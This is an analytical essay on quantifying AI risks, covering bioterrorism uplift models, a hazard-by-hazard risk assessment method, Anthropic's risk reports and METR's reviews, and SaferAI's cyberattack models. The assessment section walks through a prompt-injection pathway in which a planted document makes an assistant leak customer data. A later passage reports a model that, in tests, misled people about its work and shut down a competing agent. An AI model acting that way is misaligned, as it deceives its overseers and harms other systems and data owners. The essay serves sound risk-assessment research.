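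The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in its 2024 work on conditional trees. Specialists name events that could happen within the next few years and would change their forecast of a catastrophe. Each event becomes a branching point in a tree, with one forecast if it happens and another if it doesn't. The method is meant to find the most informative questions, so an error in one branch doesn't spread through a long product of probabilities.

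A question is informative if its answer could change the forecast a lot. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and considers two made-up questions about the next five years:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system cause $1 billion of damage while seeking power? | 10% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Will AI add a percentage point to US economic growth? | 50% | 6% | 4% |

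The forecasts in each row average out to the original 5%. The answer about growth moves the forecast by one percentage point either way. The answer about damage moves it by either 15 points or 1.7, which makes the average squared change 25 times as large. The expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score is also 25 times as large. A question can therefore be worth asking even if the answer will probably be "no".

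The most useful questions may differ from person to person. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a related study by the institute, compared people worried about AI with sceptics. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Much of the evidence that would change one group's mind would not change the other's. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, did not seem to matter much to either group's forecast.

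## A six-factor estimate of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Nearly all of Carlsmith's six probabilities were judgements about unprecedented events. A rough decomposition estimate has more evidence behind it when some of its factors are things people already count, such as university degrees or deaths in past epidemics. Righetti (2025) made such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year without help from AI, and about 1.0% a year if AI becomes much better at helping non-experts and nobody adds safeguards.

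"Lone" here covers up to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, and "epidemic" means an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups, and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, so the total risk from AI misuse in biology should be higher.

### The evidence behind each factor

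Righetti multiplies six factors separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table shows the central values assuming no AI help.

| Factor | Main evidence | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | Counts of degrees, data on wealth | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
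| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | Expert surveys, error rates in other skilled work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | Past plots and crimes | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | Case studies, rates of other violence | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Interviews with experts | 20% | 20% | 20% |
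| Deaths in such an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The six-factor estimate is far simpler than the government's 2006 assessment, whose reviewers had asked for simpler models. Anyone can change its inputs in an online calculator.

Righetti estimates the number of people with a smaller decomposition. US universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. He multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates, by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to extend the estimate from the US to the world, which gives about 87,000. He then raises the figure to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

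The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. In one earlier study, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters implied about 1% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 11% for those with PhDs, after allowing for people giving up. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who worked for at least a month, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year.

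For the practical obstacles, he uses reference classes, which are sets of similar past events. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They succeeded in 45% of all cases, but in only 26% of those involving individuals. Other classes resemble bioterrorism less closely. Only 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of class.

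The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti counts about two comparable cases among STEM graduates in 30 years, which he converts to 0.01 per million people a year. He also assumes that attempts are about as common as plots against presidents, which he puts at 32 in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. His estimate of 0.03 for STEM bachelors is midway between the two on a log scale. But the whole US population accumulates 400 million person-years in little more than a year, so he must be dividing by a much smaller group, presumably people with a relevant education. The same 32 plots come to about 0.002 per million when spread over all Americans since 1945.

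The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three component probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%. The estimate rests largely on private conversations, and Righetti withholds the details because they could help an attacker. Withholding them seems right, but it means outsiders can't check this factor.

### Multiplying by hand

The third factor is the share of people who get through, although the report's summary table labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the section on that factor, Righetti gives the numbers as success rates and argues that PhDs should do better, whereas the table's label would mean PhDs fail twice as often as everyone else. His figure for the other two groups is 33% in the summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in the text.

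With the summary's values, the expected number of successful attacks per year is:

- PhDs: 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0060
- STEM bachelors: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million = 0.0020
- Others: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 per million = 0.0007

The sum is 0.0087. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.17% a year, and multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,300 deaths a year. (Reading the label literally would also give 0.17%, by coincidence, but with AI help the result would be 2.4% instead of 1.4%.)

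The next table compares the hand calculation with Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without AI, simulated | By hand | With AI, simulated | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to succeed | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 152,000 | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 1.4 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.17% | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 1.4% |
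| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 4,300 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 34,000 |

Rounding and inconsistent inputs explain much of the gap in the first two rows. The detailed sections use 26% for practical success and 0.05%, half the summary's figure, for the laboratory success of "others". With those values, the number of capable people falls to about 98,000 and the yearly chance to 0.15%.

They don't explain the gap in deaths, since even 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. That gap comes from mixing two kinds of average, the mean and the median. Righetti gives the deaths in an epidemic a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 2.7 million, close to his 2.5 million, but a median of 1 million. The simulated 2,000 is a median, and it is much closer to 0.15% of 1 million, which is 1,500.

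He calls the 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but an expected value is a mean, and these figures are not means. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The increase due to AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

GovAI's web page about the report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives another set of figures, with an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. These may come from an earlier draft. The full report is the better source because it contains the working.

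### What AI changes in the model

The estimate with AI assumes two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who complete a demanding virology task within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. In a separate test, judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

Righetti then raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. In the hand calculation, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI and 18% with it.

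The step from 1% to 11% looks too large. Participants in a trial have a reason to keep going for three months, but by his own estimate only about a third of attackers would last that long. If only that third benefits, laboratory success rises by about 3 points instead of 10, and the yearly chance of an epidemic by hand falls from 1.4% to about 0.8%. (AI might also make people persist for longer, because they would see more progress.)

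He also doubles the share of people without a PhD who would try, reasoning that an easier attack should tempt more of them. This partly answers the main objection to the 2006 assessment, which was that it treated terrorists' choices as independent of what they could achieve. But the doubling is a guess, and one reviewer declined to raise the number because doing so seemed too speculative. Without the doubling, the hand result is again about 0.8%. Making both changes gives about 0.5%.

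Righetti keeps the share who overcome practical obstacles the same, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning. The reasoning is that this help is roughly offset by the lower ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage. That may be true, but it means the test of attack plans has no visible effect on the result.

### Eleven reviewers with the same model

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate in March and April 2025. They read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, entered their own ranges into the same six-factor model and gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's answer. They then saw a summary of each other's responses and could revise their own. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year (0.01–1%) without AI and 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) with it. Their median estimate of deaths was 2,000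 a year without AI and 8,000 with it.

This shows that the group as a whole saw no reason to move far from his numbers. It's much weaker evidence that the numbers are right, because the reviewers had already seen his estimates and used his factors. If the model leaves something out, their estimates probably leave it out too. The medians also hide large disagreements, since some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

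Righetti had warned the reviewers about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked them to condition each factor on the earlier ones, but this proved difficult. One reviewer found laboratory and practical success too closely linked to separate, and another lost track of their own opinion while working through the steps.

Forecasts from people who hadn't seen his estimates provide a better check. In the survey behind some of his factors, published as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the overall risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several capabilities. The higher death toll makes little difference to the comparison, because about 95% of the epidemics in Righetti's model would reach it. But the survey also counts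 laboratory accidents, which could explain why its baseline is twice his. The survey isn't fully independent of his estimate either, since he used other answers from it as inputs and found his five superforecasters among its participants.

The historical record can't settle the matter. Even if the true chance had been 1.4% a year, the top of his range without AI, there would have been a 66% chance of no such epidemic in 30 years.

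### Where the uncertainty comes from

For biology PhDs, the 90% ranges for the share who would attempt an attack and for the number of deaths each span a factor of 100. The ranges for the number of people and for laboratory success each span a factor of 10, and the other two are narrower. If the errors are independent, the share who would attempt an attack and the number of deaths together account for about three quarters of the estimate's variance on a log scale.

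Righetti expects willingness to be the hardest factor to narrow down, although governments may have unpublished records that would help. For the poison ricin, public sources show about one incident every three years in the US, but some specialists told him the true number of people with such intentions was over 30 times higher.

Better laboratory experiments would therefore barely narrow the range for deaths. They would help more in estimating the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it, because the deaths per epidemic are the same in both cases and cancel out. Willingness also cancels out, unless AI changes it. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either the 0.15% or the 1.0%, even if a fivefold or threefold increase would be a better estimate.

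If AI does change willingness, that effect multiplies with the effect of greater laboratory success. In the simulations, raising only the laboratory success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to 10% leaves the total below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both pushes the total above 100,000.

### Comparing the range with a $100 billion line

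OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a category of "severe harm". Righetti quotes the definition as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". In his summary he simplifies the amount to $100 billion. In his model, AI causes 12,000 extra deaths a year. He values each death at $8.75 million, based on US government guidance, for a total of $105 billion.

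That is almost exactly on the simplified line, with a range from about $10 billion to $1 trillion, so the estimate can't show on which side the risk falls. Several defensible choices would also move it:

| Change | Yearly damage from AI |
|---|---|
| None | $105 billion |
| Use the mean number of deaths instead of the median | about $440 billion |
| Use the reviewers' medians (6,000 extra deaths) | $53 billion |
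| Value a life at $3 million, which the report lists as an alternative | $36 billion |
| Count only lost economic output | $7 billion |

The last row is arguably closest to OpenAI's wording, which refers to economic damage. The part of the definition about deaths is easier to apply, because an extra 12,000 deaths a year is clearly "thousands", and even the low end of the range for total deaths with AI is above 1,000.

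The quoted definition also describes a harm without giving a probability. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and would meet the definition, so OpenAI would still have to decide what chance of one it can accept. The UK register's scale for malicious acts includes probabilities, and Righetti's central estimate would move up that scale from a likelihood of 2 to 3.

The wide range is more useful for judging a particular safeguard. Suppose one costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the added risk. It would save about $5 billion a year at the low end and $500 billion at the high end, so it is worth buying either way. Keeping the AI system off the market might prevent all of the added risk but cost $200 billion a year in lost benefits. That would be worthwhile under the mean estimate but not the median, so a better estimate would be worth paying for. Righetti recommends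 targeted safeguards that preserve most of AI's benefits for science and medicine.

### Testing the laboratory factor

AI already seems to make novices very capable on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 22% for leading experts. But it is unclear how much such scores matter in practice, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that even Anthropic was unsure in early 2026 how its test results translated into real help for an attacker.

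Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as one of the senior authors, tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

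A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which is fairly good evidence that those models fell short of a 10-point improvement, at least on these tasks. The models may still have helped. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and Hong and colleagues, pooling all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. If AI made STEM bachelors 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the risk in the six-factor model would rise by only about 9%.

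The trial also tested the forecasts of the kind of people whose judgements went into the model. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be careful with expert surveys of laboratory success, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

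After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. So an improvement of 20 percentage points added at most half a point to their estimate, whereas in Righetti's model an improvement of 10 points, together with better attack plans, adds almost a full point. The two estimates are for different outcomes, but this is another sign that his model may overstate how much laboratory success raises the risk.

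The trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The forecasters had expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If bad advice was the main obstacle, those forecasts could be too low.

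## Hazard-by-hazard assessment of an AI system

Righetti's six factors cover only epidemics that a handful of people cause on purpose. A company about to release a general-purpose AI system also has to consider cyberattacks, accidents, manipulation and anything else the system might make possible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest method so far for listing and scoring all of these hazards. The method looks useful for finding hazards that shorter estimates leave out. But nobody seems to have published a completed assessment that uses it, so there is no evidence yet that the scores are accurate or that two teams would agree on them.

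### Sixty places to look for hazards

The method comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit, and adapts the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) that engineers make for reactors and spacecraft. Because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, Wisakanto and colleagues instead use "aspects", which are features of the system or its surroundings where a harm could start or end up.

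| Category | Groups | Aspects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 | 32 | Inductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | Software engineering, life sciences |
| Affordances (what lets the system act) | 1 | 6 | Access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains (where harm ends up) | 3 | 18 | People's privacy, public institutions, ecosystems |

Below the aspects come two levels of specific hazards, but the entries there are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

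Assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well, such as planning a fraud, and from doing something badly, such as misjudging the state of a power plant. More thorough assessments also cover combinations of aspects. For example, a system that reasons well and knows a lot about cybersecurity may become dangerous only once it has privileged access to a network.

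### One hazard from start to finish

Wisakanto and colleagues describe an AI assistant that looks up documents in a database before it answers. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later follows them and sends out confidential data. They don't score this example, so the probabilities below are made up. Each one is for an insurance company over one year and assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

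| Part of the pathway | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its database | – |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions | 30% |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document | 50% |
| Propagation | It retrieves the document for a routine query and follows the instructions | 20% |
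| Hazard near the harm | It sends customers' data to the attacker | 40% |
| Terminal aspect | The customers' privacy and security | – |

The product is 1.2%. Tests can supply some of the inputs. If a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) got the assistant to follow planted instructions in 20% of attempts, assessors could start from that figure. They would still have to judge how closely real attackers resemble the red team.

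The assessors then convert the probability into one of nine likelihood levels, most of which are a factor of ten wide. Level 8 is anything above 1 in 10, and 1.2% falls into level 7, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Severity has six levels:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
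| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

If the data breach costs $30 million, its severity is 1. A lookup table turns likelihood 7 and severity 1 into a risk level of 4, on a scale from 0 to 9. Assessors can also enter a worse version of the same scenario. A breach that costs ten times as much and is a tenth as likely would also get a 4.

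The risk level of 4 is much less precise than the numbers behind it. The expected loss in the example is $360,000 a year, but the same pair of levels covers expected losses from $100,000 to $20 million a year. Also, if the chance that an attacker submits a document is 20% instead of 30%, the product falls to 0.8% and the risk level falls to 3.

The severity table also seems to contain mistakes. It starts level 4 at $40 billion, but the threshold should probably be $400 billion, since every other level up to 5 counts one death as $10 million. Wisakanto and colleagues also list Hurricane Katrina, which cost well over $40 billion, as an example of level 3. For unemployment, level 4 starts at 12 million people, but level 5, which is more severe, starts at 15,000. These look like typing errors, but an assessor who follows the table would rate a $100 billion disaster one level too high.

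Like other risk matrices, the lookup table can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 30% chance of 5,000 deaths gets a 7, while a 1 in 3,000 chance of 40 million deaths gets a 6, although its expected deaths are about nine times as high. This is an odd result for a method meant to draw attention to catastrophes. The table assigns no level to probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. For the worst catastrophes, the risk level drops from 6 just above this gap to 0 below it.

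### A report card of maximums

The workbook is a spreadsheet that sorts the scenarios into the ten aspect groups. Its report card shows the highest risk level in each group and the highest overall. The poisoned document belongs to the group "agency", which includes managing data autonomously. If another scenario in that group got a 7, the card would show that instead, and the poisoned document would appear only in the full log and in a count of scenarios by likelihood and severity. When a team still disagrees after discussing a scenario, it uses the highest estimate.

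A big advantage of taking the maximum instead of the sum is that it avoids counting the same hazard more than once. The categories overlap on purpose, so assessors may find the poisoned document again under access control, system cybersecurity and customers' privacy, and a sum would then count it four times.

But the maximum can understate the total risk. If sixty independent scenarios each have a 2% chance, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them happens, yet the card would still show the level for 2%. The result also depends on how finely the assessors split the hazards. If they divide a 5% chance of a devastating attack into ten methods at 0.5% each, the highest risk level drops from 7 to 6, though nothing about the system has changed.

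Random errors have the opposite effect and raise the highest score, because the highest of many uncertain scores is often an overestimate. Suppose all scenarios have the same true risk level and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one level. The highest of 10 scores will then be about 1.5 levels too high on average, and the highest of 60 about 2.3. Two report cards are therefore comparable only if both teams wrote similar numbers of scenarios and split them equally finely.

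### A catalogue without likelihoods

Assessors who run out of ideas for hazards can consult the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. Peter Slattery and colleagues published it in 2024 with 777 entries. They searched the research literature and consulted experts, found 43 existing classifications of AI risk, and copied out the risks in each. They sorted the entries by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after release) and by subject, such as misinformation or discrimination. Later versions contain more than 1,600 entries.

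The repository is a good check for missing rows, but it has no likelihoods or severities to add up. Counting entries doesn't help either. The same risk can appear several times because several authors described it, so the count shows how much people have written about a risk, which can differ greatly from how dangerous it is. (Newspapers in the 1970s had the same problem with homicide and disease.)

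Filling the gaps with small default probabilities would be worse than leaving them empty, because together they can imply a high overall risk. If each of the 777 original entries independently had a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, there would be a 54% chance of at least one happening that year.

### What the long list finds and what it costs

Carlsmith's premises don't cover the poisoned document because the assistant isn't seeking power, and Righetti's factors don't cover it because the attacker isn't making a weapon. Neither covers an AI system that gives bad advice to power plant operators. Estimators can't include such hazards in a short chain unless they already know which harm to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method analyses each hazard less deeply than a specialised one would, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems the right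 priority for a company that doesn't yet know its worst risk.

This breadth requires many judgements. Suppose assessors write a competence scenario and an incompetence scenario for each of the 43 aspects where a harm can start, and one scenario for each of the 18 impact domains, making 104 in total. If each scenario has four uncertain steps and a severity, like the poisoned document example, assessors must make 520 judgements. The 61 aspects also form 1,830 pairs, which could produce more scenarios. The version that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for ordinary use scores the ten groups instead. By the same count, it has 17 scenarios and 45 pairs, which require 310 judgements if every pair produces a scenario.

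SaferAI, a non-profit that has built its own models of AI-assisted cyberattack, says that choosing scenarios can be overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by providing quicker versions of the assessment and telling assessors to start with the hazards that seem most severe. This keeps the work manageable, but the initial ranking relies on the same intuition that a systematic search was supposed to correct. Wisakanto and colleagues also leave assessors to decide when they have considered enough scenarios for an aspect.

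It is hard to say how well this works in practice. The project's website, PRA for AI, offers an alpha version of the workbook from November 2024 and lists a detailed case study as an upcoming feature. The closest thing to a published application is *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). Chin borrows the idea of pathways and maps them for six risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but deliberately leaves out the numbers.

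No one has published a test of whether assessors agree. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. In their comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high for its coverage of threats to society and low for objectivity. A test would be fairly simple. Several teams could score the same system separately, and researchers could compare the scores before the teams discuss them. Perfect agreement is too much to expect. If two assessors' estimates of a probability each have random errors with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, they will choose the same likelihood level only about 27% of the time.

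### What regulators and developers ask for

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries. Current rules also allow very simple estimates. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Chin's summary, the code names cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as systemic risks, and defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a model might cause them.

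Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they can choose the format. An estimate may be a range of probabilities with an amount of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". A company could therefore make anywhere from zero to hundreds of numerical judgements.

Developers' safety policies don't fill this gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI assessed the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. They criticised one developer for giving minimal detail on severity and probability, and argued that companies should estimate both explicitly.

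Anthropic states its conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's 186-page risk report of August 2026 raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

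The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes some of the behaviour behind the change. In tests, the model Claude Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent in a shared workspace. None of the 61 aspects is specifically about interactions between AI systems, so an assessor working through the list could easily have missed that hazard. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence might still support "very low". Without a definition of either term, readers can't tell whether the difference is a factor of 2 or 100.

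METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed both of Anthropic's 2026 reports. The first rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. In October 2026 METR reviewed the "low" rating for misalignment and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

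### What a number would have added

Anthropic and METR both rate the risk as "low", but for different reasons. A rough decomposition estimate with three factors would show the difference, which can't be seen from the one-word rating. The numbers below are made up, and neither organisation has published anything like them.

| | Trusts the safeguards | Trusts the lack of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model tries to cause serious harm within a year | 1% | 20% |
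| Chance that monitoring and other safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it is then capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Total if the last factor is 10% for the next model | 0.01% | 1% |

Both columns put the risk at 1 in 10,000 today. If the next model is much more capable, the risk rises a hundredfold in the second column and stays the same in the first. Someone who accepts the second column should want a new assessment before every large jump in capability, and shouldn't be much reassured by the current rating.

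METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Ord and colleagues' formula for unsound arguments can express this doubt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assessment missed something important, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the original estimate. Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong, so the best way to lower it would be to find out whether Anthropic's tests can detect a misaligned model.

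A full register would be more useful for deciding what to fix. For example, it could show whether most of the risk comes from agents with access to Anthropic's own computers or from models that customers use. It would do less to settle METR's main doubt, because assessors would fill in many of the rows from the same tests.

Anthropic could reasonably object that these numbers would be guesses, and that readers might take them too seriously, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study. A developer could also choose factors that make its product look safe. But calling the risk "low" also relies on a guess, and reviewers can dispute a number more precisely. METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version. If Anthropic had published an estimate, METR could have raised the probability that the safeguards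 fail and shown how much this mattered, without revealing the examples.

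## Nine detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI released nine bottom-up models of how criminals and states might use AI to attack computer systems. They provide the kind of numbers that Anthropic's risk reports lack, though only for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. The totals are very uncertain, with a 90% range of about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for one ransomware scenario. Nobody seems to have checked the models against real attacks, and it is still unclear whether they are more accurate than asking experts for the total directly.

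### Choosing nine attacks

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attackers, its target and the type of attack. It rates attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). There were far too many possible combinations to model, so SaferAI worked with four cybersecurity experts to pick nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

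| Attackers (RAND level) | Target | Attack | Expected damage with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (1) | Small and medium-sized firms | Invoice fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| Small criminal group (2) | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Small criminal group (2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
| Professional criminals (3) | Banks, shops, telecoms companies | Overloading online services | Higher |
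| Professional criminals (3) | Smaller firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Professional criminals (3) | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading cyber institutions (4) | Smaller infrastructure | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading cyber institutions (4) | Large infrastructure | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state unit (5) | Defence contractors | Espionage | Lower |

SaferAI chose these scenarios partly because it expected AI to help in them, so the "seven out of nine" result is weak evidence that AI helps with most cyberattacks. The nine totals also don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, because the modellers kept each scenario narrow to make it easier to estimate.

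The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. SaferAI wanted to see whether AI would let attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of this, and the sabotage models gave mixed results.

### The ransomware scenario without AI

Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, the estimate without AI is

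10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

So far this is an ordinary rough decomposition estimate. Most of the model's detail goes into estimating the 6.4% chance of success. The modellers start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 stages, and keep only the stages where failure would end the attack. The ransomware scenario has 11 such stages, two of which are assumed always to succeed. Each stage's probability of success assumes that the attacker has passed the previous stage. To get 6.4%, the other nine probabilities must average about 74%. If AI raised all nine to 80%, the attack's chance of success would roughly double, to 13%.

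The other three factors depend heavily on judgement. Data on failed attacks is scarce, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 a year from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes per criminal and 400 from the number of payouts a group might need to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The damage estimate is $650,000 for recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, which assumes 30% of victims pay $550,000.

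They also compared the ransom estimate with a total from the analytics firm Chainalysis. The ten groups would together collect about $20 million a year. These groups have about 100 members in total, out of perhaps 3,000 people who carry out such attacks. If all 3,000 earned the same, ransoms would total $600 million a year, and Chainalysis put the 2024 total at $813 million. This makes the ransom estimate plausible, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the comparison doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs.

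### Linking test scores to attacks

To add AI to the models, SaferAI needed a measure that rises as AI systems improve. It considered more than 20 sets of cybersecurity tests and chose Cybench, which has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. The modellers ranked the tasks in each set by difficulty and linked every uncertain factor to one of the two sets.

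They then asked experts to suppose that criminals have unrestricted use of an AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts estimated how many groups would attempt this kind of attack and how likely a group would be to pass a given stage. Their estimates for several levels of difficulty give a curve from test score to risk, so anyone can look up the risk from a new AI system without asking the experts again.

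This works only if the tests measure something relevant to the factor. SaferAI linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its exercises involve cryptography, but concedes that ransom size may have little to do with either test. Several experts on its panel also found it hard to say what a hacking score implies about persuading a victim to pay.

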